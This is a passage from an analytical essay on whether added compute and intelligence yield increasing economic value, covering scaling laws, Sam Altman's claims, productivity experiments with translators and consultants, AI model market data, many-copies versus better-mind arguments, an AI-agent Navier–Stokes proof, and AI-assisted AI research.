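However, compute also depends on physical things, including chips, factories and power stations, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* counts computers and robots as physical capital. If we count them that way, growth in Restrepo's economy is still physically limited by how quickly it can build more computers and robots.

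Sometimes thinking can replace a physical input, as AlphaFold's predictions replace many laboratory measurements of proteins. In *The Eternal Complement*, an essay published by OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog in October 2026, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski describe two possible futures. In one, better reasoning and simulation get so much from each experiment that science needs fewer of them. In the other, nature is too complicated for this, and civilization has to keep adding laboratories, factories and energy to test its ideas.

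The history of astronomy fits the second future better. Galileo transformed astronomy with two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. But humans designed both, so we can't infer from this history how much a far better reasoner could learn from the observations we already have.

Organising 300 institutions also takes intelligence, and AI might do more of that work. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, distinguish AI systems' individual skills from their ability to work together. Imas expects the more visible changes to come from better coordination, which could let firms grow far larger than today. Most AI benchmarks do not yet measure coordination.

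Other limits come from the need for permission. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and clinical trials to hold back medicine more than ever as AI speeds up the earlier stages of research. She compares this with housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have known for decades how to make it better. When she said this to an employee of an AI company, he answered that AI would soon be extremely persuasive. Even if he is right, opponents of new housing could use it too.

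Relaxing a physical limit also takes time. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article by Kording and Marinescu, reports that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build. Suppose AI helped an economy double its physical inputs every two years, while intelligence grew tenfold every year. With r at −1, output would soon grow only as fast as the physical inputs, doubling every two years. That is still far faster than any large economy has grown for long.

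## What added compute buys in AI systems

The fifth premise of the argument from humans is that compute gives machines more of the same quantity that cleverer people have more of. Developers get better models when they spend more on compute. But the best-established measurements are of how well a model predicts text, which is linked to what the model is worth only through several intermediate steps.

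### What scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A 25% probability means a loss of 2 bits, and a 50% probability means 1 bit. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that average loss falls smoothly over about seven tenfold increases in compute.

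A later scaling law, named after a model called Chinchilla, separates the loss L into three parts:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the irreducible error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists several estimates of the exponents, including 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. With those values, halving the last two terms takes about 7.2 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so each halving takes about 47 times as much compute.

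The same drop in a model's average loss can reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and depends on one surprising step. A model that gives the right token at that step a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits there. If a better model gives that token a probability of 50%, the loss at that step falls by 9 bits, but the average loss per token over the whole proof falls by only 0.009 bits. Predicting commas slightly better could lower the average by the same amount, but would be worth almost nothing.

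### Training compute and ability

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark scores for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how high the best ones scored at each level of training compute. These top scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The best models trained with 10²⁴ calculations scored about 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on difficult science questions.

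Those scores also depend on post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Before post-training, models built with more compute often scored lower than models built with less. Post-training raised scores only a little on tests of knowledge but a lot on mathematics and following instructions. On four of the six benchmarks, the best score at a given level of compute barely changed over time, but in mathematics it kept rising. More compute therefore improves many abilities, but by different amounts, and some also depend heavily on what else the developer does.

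Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found similarly uneven gains. Above 10²⁴ calculations, accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in compute by about 12 percentage points on the science questions and about 17 on the mathematics problems, although the mathematics scores varied much more from model to model.

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens near the top may show only that the benchmark has no harder questions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizon, a measure with no maximum developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

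Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in their algorithms. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Llama's developers trained its larger models on the same text as the smaller ones, which may explain part of the levelling off, and adjusting for this improved the fit. However, the researchers had only two families and inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

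We can estimate the factor from their other figures. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms also made each unit of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. These rates imply that compute accounts for about half of the growth, so a tenfold increase in compute without better algorithms would make the time horizon roughly three times as long.

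The time horizon has kept growing at least as fast since then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's 2026 figures, in which the time horizon doubles every four to seven months. But the tasks come from software and research, so their length does not measure general intelligence. The curve is steeper than the benchmark curves partly because it uses a different unit.

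### Inference compute and extra copies

A model is trained once but uses inference compute every time it answers. Hao and Merrill use the approximation that a model needs 6 calculations per parameter for each token of training text and 2 for each token it writes. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute as writing 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Reasoning for 100,000 tokens before answering a hard question takes about 100 times as much compute as writing one of those short answers, but still a tiny fraction of what training took.

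Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Since models that reason at length appeared in September 2024, the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Reasoning models also receive extra training in how to reason, so the faster gains are not due to inference compute alone.

Inference compute can also be used to run more copies of a model. Tadepalli argues that no number of copies of a weak model can replace a strong one, just as no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the work consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI can do only some of them. Adding copies therefore raises research output only up to a limit, which is higher for a more capable model because it can do more of the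 tasks. The limit is 5.9 times what the human researchers produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 35 times if it can do three-quarters.

### Altman's claims

Altman's claims in *Three Observations*, from February 2025, were that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources and that value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence. If we treat compute, C, as the only resource, the first claim is:

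A = k ln C

Suppose first that value is merely exponential in ability, so V = e^(bA). Substituting for A gives:

V = e^(bk ln C) = C^(bk)

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value is C^p, where p = bk. One more unit of compute adds about pC^(p−1) of value. As compute grows, this amount shrinks if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Returns to compute can therefore diminish even though value rises exponentially with intelligence.

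If value grows faster than exponentially with ability, this limit eventually stops applying. In the last column of the table, the first tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by 1.26, and each later factor is 1.58 times the one before.

| Compute | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 1.5 | Value if faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 32 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
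| 1,000 | 32 | 31,600 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 40 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 31.6 million | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 3,980 |

In the faster-than-exponential column, each of the first five tenfold increases in compute raises value less than tenfold, so returns diminish here too. The sixth multiplies value by 12.6, and returns increase from then on. Altman could therefore be right about the shape of the curve even if returns to compute diminish for a long time.

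Altman supports the first claim with scaling laws, which he says are accurate over many orders of magnitude. They are good evidence that spending more brings predictable improvements, but they measure loss, not intelligence. He also says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, citing the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gives no evidence that value rises faster than exponentially.

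Altman concludes from that claim that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. But investment could keep growing even if the claim were false. Suppose p is 0.5, and a developer that spends $100 million on compute creates $1 billion of value. Spending more is worthwhile up to $2.5 billion, after which each extra dollar creates less than a dollar of value. If compute then becomes ten times cheaper, the limit rises to $25 billion. So even with diminishing returns, investment can grow exponentially as long as the price of compute falls exponentially.

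Hao and Merrill studied this question with a model of a company that sells access to its AI. In their model, quality rises with the size of the AI model and the amount of training text, but ever more slowly. If the price that buyers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, companies now spend more on training than would maximise their profits. The spending makes sense only if extra quality hardly loses value to buyers as AI models improve, so that doubling the quality of an already good one raises the price about 1.7-fold. Even then, by their equations, ten times the training compute would not quite double revenue. Alternatively, companies may be overspending, or expecting profits that the equations leave out. Hao and Merrill assume that the price never rises faster than quality does, so their results can't test Altman's claim about value.

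### What professionals gain from stronger models

The most direct evidence on compute and value comes from two experiments by the economist Ali Merali. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) describes the first, which randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The translators put short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for each translation that experienced professionals graded at 6 or more out of 7.

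For each tenfold rise in the model's training compute, the translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%, or $0.19 from an average of $1.18. The slower half of the translators, judged by a first task without AI, gained more. Their time fell by 21.1% for each tenfold rise, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

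A millionfold rise in compute is six tenfold rises. If each one multiplies earnings by 1.161, together they multiply earnings by 1.161⁶, or about 2.4. In the derivation above, this corresponds to a p of only about 0.065. Merali fitted a straight line instead, which adds $0.19 for each tenfold rise and multiplies earnings by about 2.0 over all six.

Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since the models in the experiment covered only slightly more than two tenfold increases in compute. The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the gain for each tenfold increase could be from about $0.04 to $0.34, which would compound to between 1.2 and 4.6 times the earnings. Two tenfold increases are also too few to tell whether the gains are speeding up, as Altman's claim would require.

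Merali (2025) reports the second experiment in a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The participants were more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did tasks such as analysing test results and preparing slides. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. People with any of the 13 models earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without AI.

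Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this to compute and the rest to better algorithms. A tenfold rise in compute alone cut the time by about 6%, so a millionfold rise would make people about 1.4 times as fast. However, an effect of that size would appear by chance about 31% of the time if compute made no difference, so the split between compute and algorithms is uncertain.

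People using a model can lose the gains in quality that come from added compute. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the models' own answers improved by about half a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6. People working without AI averaged 3.5, while those working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved weak models' answers but made strong models' answers worse.

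Merali estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and an average productivity gain on those tasks of 175%. The 175% figure assumes task times keep falling by 8% a year. With the 81% gain people achieved in the experiment, the same calculation gives about 9%, so a little more than half of the estimate depends on future progress.

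### Why the experiments may understate the value of compute

Both experiments used models that are now old. The largest in the translation study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Participants in the second study could only exchange text with a chatbot that had almost no access to other tools. This probably partly explains why AI helped less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart and emailing it. A year of AI progress cut the time spent on those tasks by about 4.8%, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with 10.7% for the other tasks.

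Neither experiment let a model work independently. When a person has to read, check and edit everything, their speed limits the gain, however good the model is. An agent that finishes the whole task removes that limit, and the models' unedited answers received high grades, which suggests that such an agent could be worth far more than a faster assistant. Both experiments also gave people work they could already do, so neither could measure the value of work that was previously impossible.

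Earnings per translator also don't account for how many people share a model. Suppose a developer spends an extra $900 million to train a model with ten times the compute, and each user gains $0.19 a minute, or $11.40 an hour. If 10,000 people each use the model for 100 hours a year, they gain $11.4 million a year, far too little to justify the extra training. If a million people do, they gain $1.14 billion in the first year. Larger models also take more compute to run, which would reduce the net gain. But when enough people share a model, a small improvement for each user can justify a very large training cost, unlike with a human education that benefits mainly one worker.

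### What buyers pay for stronger models

The choices companies make between stronger and cheaper AI models to build software on are evidence of what extra capability is worth to them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where buyers can easily switch models. At the same price and with other features equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another, as measured from benchmark scores, had about 15 times the other's share of use.

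Their estimates imply that buyers would be equally likely to choose the stronger model or the weaker one if the stronger model cost 53 times as much. That figure is probably far too high, because if buyers cared so little about price, sellers could earn more by charging more. The economists also could not separate the effect of price from hidden advantages of expensive models, such as reliability. If buyers were about three times as sensitive to price as estimated, the figure would be only about four.

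The advantage of a stronger model also depends on the task. One standard deviation more capability multiplied a model's share by about 21 in programming but by only about 1.7 in trivia. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, suggests that some buyers accept high prices because code that saves a programmer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars the model costs. Hobbyists and other cost-conscious users tend to choose cheap models.

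Posted prices also show a large premium for reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that it averages 31.5 times in flagship models, and interprets it as a reward for innovation that competitors limit. But a posted price is weaker evidence than a purchase, and price differences don't reflect ability alone. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. The open-source models still had less than 30% of the use, according to a passage quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers of closed models must value abilities that the benchmarks miss, or something other than ability.

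Buyers seem to want more intelligence as it gets cheaper. A 2026 version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. The newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes its finding that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If buyers had no use for more ability, they would have kept the old models and paid less.

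However, much of what customers pay for is a model's lead over the alternatives. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a leading model loses half of its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, although the model does not change. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. The market grew so quickly that the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned nearly as many dollars as before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that model's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

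So a developer's revenue from a stronger model includes money that its rivals would otherwise have earned, as in the contest between Anna and Ben for a job. But Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that when a developer improves its model, the profit it takes from rivals is only about three-quarters as large as the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. If so, the improvement is worth more to everyone combined than to the developer. The estimate assumes that rivals don't change their investment plans in response.

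## Whether the human evidence applies to AI

The sixth premise of the argument from humans is that the relation between intelligence and value among people continues beyond the human range. The best data on earnings stop at an IQ of about 135, and the data on discoveries stop at around 160. Machines also differ from people in ways that no study of people can cover, since nobody can copy a person, speed one up or enlarge a person's working memory.

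### The narrow human range

Human brains have nearly the same design, even when people seem very different. IQ scores don't measure how large the differences between people are on an absolute scale, but suppose such a scale exists and almost everyone falls between 95 and 105 on it. The table gives three possible relations between ability and value.

| Ability | Value if it levels off | Value if it rises steadily | Value if it accelerates |
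|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.9 | 95 | 95.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 105 | 104.9 | 105 | 105.1 |
| 200 | 163 | 200 | 272 |
| 300 | 186 | 300 | 739 |

Within the human range, the curves are almost identical. In the outcomes Brown and colleagues studied, ability accounted for at most about a quarter of the differences between people, so luck and circumstances would easily hide such a small bend. But at 300, the accelerating curve gives four times the value of the one that levels off.

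The studies that found no plateau among people therefore fit all three curves. They would be better evidence if the human range were wide on the absolute scale, because a curve about to flatten would already show some bend. Nobody knows how wide the range is, so the human data give us no reason to raise or lower an estimate for machines.

People differ much more in skills they have practised. A chess grandmaster beats a novice every time, although their brains have the same basic design. A machine can practise far more than any person, so it may do things no person can, even if it is no better at learning. Studies of IQ don't measure this advantage because they compare people who have had roughly the same amount of time to learn.

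### Copies, speed and memory

A company can run more copies of an AI model just by adding computers, whereas it usually has to hire another human genius away from someone else. Copying could make AI worth far more in total than the human evidence suggests. But it also lowers the value each extra copy adds, for the same reason that geniuses would earn less if there were more of them.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that growth in compute would produce superintelligence through copying, even if no model ever got beyond the human level, according to the Chinese news article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (新智元, 2026). If a company starts with 1,000 copies and has ten times as many each year, it has 100 million after five years. The article sets the threshold for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. If the 100 million copies each thought 100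 times as fast as a person, in less than half an hour they could put in as many hours of work as 50,000 experts do in ten years.

Doing ten years' worth of thinking in parallel in half an hour is unlikely to produce ten years of scientific progress, because many steps in research depend on earlier ones and some have to wait for an experiment.

Copies of one model may also tend to try the same approach. Suppose each of 100 people has a 5% chance of trying the right approach to a problem. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 99.4%. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5% chance all try the same approach, the chance stays at 5%. A developer can vary the approaches by giving the copies different instructions, but 100 copies are still likely to be less varied than 100 people.

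Greater speed helps with work that copies of an AI can't divide among themselves. If each step of a 1,000-step argument depends on the one before, 1,000 thinkers are hardly faster than one. But a machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do 40 years of a person's thinking in about five months. It would still fail at a problem that an equally able person couldn't solve in any amount of time.

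Extra copies are therefore like extra workers, and extra speed is like extra time. But we would call someone with a far larger working memory more intelligent, because she could solve problems that a room full of people with ordinary memories could not. Smith makes a similar argument in Noahpinion against Chollet's view that people can get most of a machine's advantages from external tools. He argues that people have to simplify a pattern enough to explain it to one another before they can work on it together, while a machine can work with all of it at once.

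### One exceptional mathematician or 10,000 competent ones

A thought experiment helps separate the value of better minds from the value of more minds. Suppose a proof needs three ideas. In any year, a competent mathematician has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each idea, and an exceptional one has a 1 in 10 chance.

If mathematicians can tell that an idea is right as soon as they see it, they can publish it and move on to the next. A group of 10,000 competent mathematicians would find each idea about ten times a year, so on average they would have all three within about four months, compared with about 30 years for the exceptional mathematician.

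Now suppose each idea looks useless without the others, so one person has to find all three in the same year. A competent mathematician has a 1 in 1 billion chance of doing this, and the group has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The exceptional mathematician's chance is 1 in 1,000, so it would take a million competent mathematicians to match her. If the proof needed only two ideas, she and the group would be equally likely to succeed. If it needed four, she would be 10,000 times as likely as the group to succeed.

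More minds can therefore replace a better one when they can recognise partial progress, but they also have to recognise the complete answer when one of them finds it. Mathematicians can check a proof, but if 10,000 analysts each propose a ten-year strategy for a company, the best one may be among those proposals and nobody will know which it is.

### Smith's case for quantity

Smith concedes that machines may never be as far above people in intelligence as people are above dogs. He still thinks they could transform production, because they combine human-style intelligence with the abilities of ordinary computers.

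One of his reasons is that AI can be copied, which he compares to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. Robots would extend this advantage to physical work, and cheap batteries make them more practical. A robot doesn't need to carry the computers that control it, since a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant. Each person would then have many more machines to work with, much as in the industrial revolution.

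Smith also expects AI to spread knowledge that nobody has written down. His example is Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee could explain how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks that different people use without always noticing. If AI could learn such tricks from cameras and sensors, weaker firms could catch up faster. The best firms might also improve faster, but they would have less reason to invent new methods if rivals could quickly copy them.

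He says that this depends only on handling a lot of data quickly, not on raw intelligence. That is probably too strong, because when trials are scarce, a better reasoner gets more out of each one. Suppose a factory can try 20 small changes a week and only 1% of the possible changes help. An AI that picks changes at random finds an improvement about once every five weeks, but if it chooses well enough that 10% of its suggestions help, it finds two a week.

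His other reason is cloud laws, patterns that people can't grasp but AI may be able to use. He again attributes this ability to a computer's memory rather than its intelligence. But general intelligence includes the ability to learn, so a machine that can learn patterns no person can is more intelligent in that respect. Cloud laws would then be an example of high returns to intelligence beyond the human range.

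People on the other side argue that some problems need a better mind, no matter how many weaker minds are available. Tadepalli's example of first-year students and Yudkowsky's of chimpanzees and linear algebra resemble the version of the thought experiment in which one mind has to combine several ideas. Smith's factories resemble the version in which workers can recognise each small improvement. Both sides could be right about the problems they describe, so the value of greater ability depends on how common each kind of problem is.

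### Mathematics

The most famous test case is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that the equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending one another 2.7 million messages.

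Before that, nearly 100 of the agents had spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and proved that these equations can break down too. That took about 5,000 hours of agents' work, while the Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000, or roughly 180 times as many. This makes it look as if the Navier–Stokes result came from using so many agents.

But the agents' ability was rising too. They ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they switched to a version with further training during the project. OpenAI did not report giving the same problem to 10,000 copies of an older model, or to 100 copies of the new one. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much of the success came from the agents' ability and how much from the number of copies.

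OpenAI did organise the agents in a way that made good use of their numbers. It gave separate groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the equations always behave well and others the opposite. It encouraged the groups to take different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas. It also gave the agents the Euler proof as a starting point. The agents could therefore build on partial progress, as in the version of the thought experiment that favours the 10,000 competent mathematicians.

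People had already supplied an important part of the quality. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So did Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used several AI models to solve closely related problems. Most researchers in the field were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown. Martínez-Zoroa instead developed a way to build one by hand from an infinite series of layers that are each well behaved. By 2023 he and Córdoba had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down, but only under an outside force too irregular to meet the conditions of the prize problem. The AI systems worked out how to make the force smooth.

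This history fits the view that a few unusual minds find the key idea for solving a problem and many others can then finish the work. But it is only one case, and an unusual idea may owe as much to luck or independence as to exceptional ability. It also doesn't show that machines could not have found the idea, since the agents always had it.

The proof also illustrates how loosely performance and value can be connected. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. Quanta Magazine notes that the result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous. For now, the result is valuable mostly to people who want to understand the equations.

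FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is better evidence of rising ability. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Running more copies of a model would not raise its score that much unless the copies could tell which of their answers were right. But the scores don't measure what a model's work is worth, because the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers.

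Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, which helps AI learn and use large numbers of agents. A computer can grade a model's answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train the model on its own successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in these two fields. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Checking can become a bottleneck even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with computer-checked proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof can also be correct but hard for people to learn from. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most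 horrendous I have ever read".

### AI research

If AI helps improve AI, a small gain in ability could be worth much more than the human evidence suggests, because each gain would help produce the next.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rest is mostly evidence of greater ability, because running more agents does not in itself make each one more likely to succeed.

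In a survey of 101 people in the same OpenAI report, the typical respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six researchers with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents make each researcher about 1.7 times as productive. But agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, so on these figures each agent workday adds only about an eighth of what a researcher does in a day. This fraction is very approximate, because the question was hypothetical and an agent can run for a long time without achieving much. Still, it suggests that much of the gain comes from running many agents.

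The people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from humans, but Codex had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

Faster work on some tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In a LessWrong post, Kwa considers a case in which other work strictly limits the gains from faster coding. For example, if a researcher spends half her time coding and can't skip the rest of her work, even instant coding would only double her output. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments.

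Overall progress at Anthropic may also have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal records and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. But the estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

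The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length, and agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have received the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the speed-up is a single gain from a better training method and isn't evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. METR's view is partly compatible, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Later progress could help distinguish the two explanations, because a single gain should not lead to a second speed-up.

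Two statements from Google DeepMind seem to conflict but could both be true. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The October statement is better evidence about the rate of progress because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement about causes.

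The gap between benchmarks and real work is large in AI research too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models in September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them.

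The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible or may depend on information that nobody gave the agent. But human assistants also have to deal with vague instructions, so these failures still reduce what the agents are worth. Scores on easily checked tasks therefore probably overstate how much an AI system can do in ordinary research.

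### The economy

Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Todd argues that revenue probably understates AI's value to buyers, because competition from open-source models keeps prices low.

The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up, so faster growth doesn't by itself show that each gain in ability is worth more than the last. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the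 first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

Revenue also combines the effects of better models, more customers and more use by each customer. To isolate the value of ability, we would have to measure what changes when the same people get a stronger model, as in Merali's experiments, where the gains from added compute were modest. Easy checking also explains some of the rise in revenue. Buyers pay far more for extra capability in programming than in trivia, and a programmer can often test code by running it.

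So far the effects on the wider economy are small. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Noahpinion describes productivity growth as fairly strong but nothing amazing.

Either the obstacles that Teslo describes or the diminishing returns that Chollet suspects could explain these small effects, and we can't tell which from the figures. We would expect little growth if returns to intelligence were low, but also if most firms had barely begun to use AI or lacked the physical inputs to make use of it. The effect on total output also depends on the industry's size. An industry that makes up 0.1% of an economy adds only 0.7% to total output if it grows eightfold in a year.

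Profits are even harder to interpret. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. A company can use AI heavily and see no extra profit if its competitors use it too. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a tax return from $200 to $150. The first accountant to use it can keep charging $220 and raise her profit from $20 to $70 per return. Once every accountant uses it, competition lowers the price to about $170, so her profit returns to about $20 and her clients save about $50 per return.

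Evidence about clever people's earnings is a poor guide to the value of AI. A very able accountant can earn more than her rivals because they can't buy her ability. But competing firms can all buy the same AI model, so most of its value may go to customers rather than to the firms' profits.
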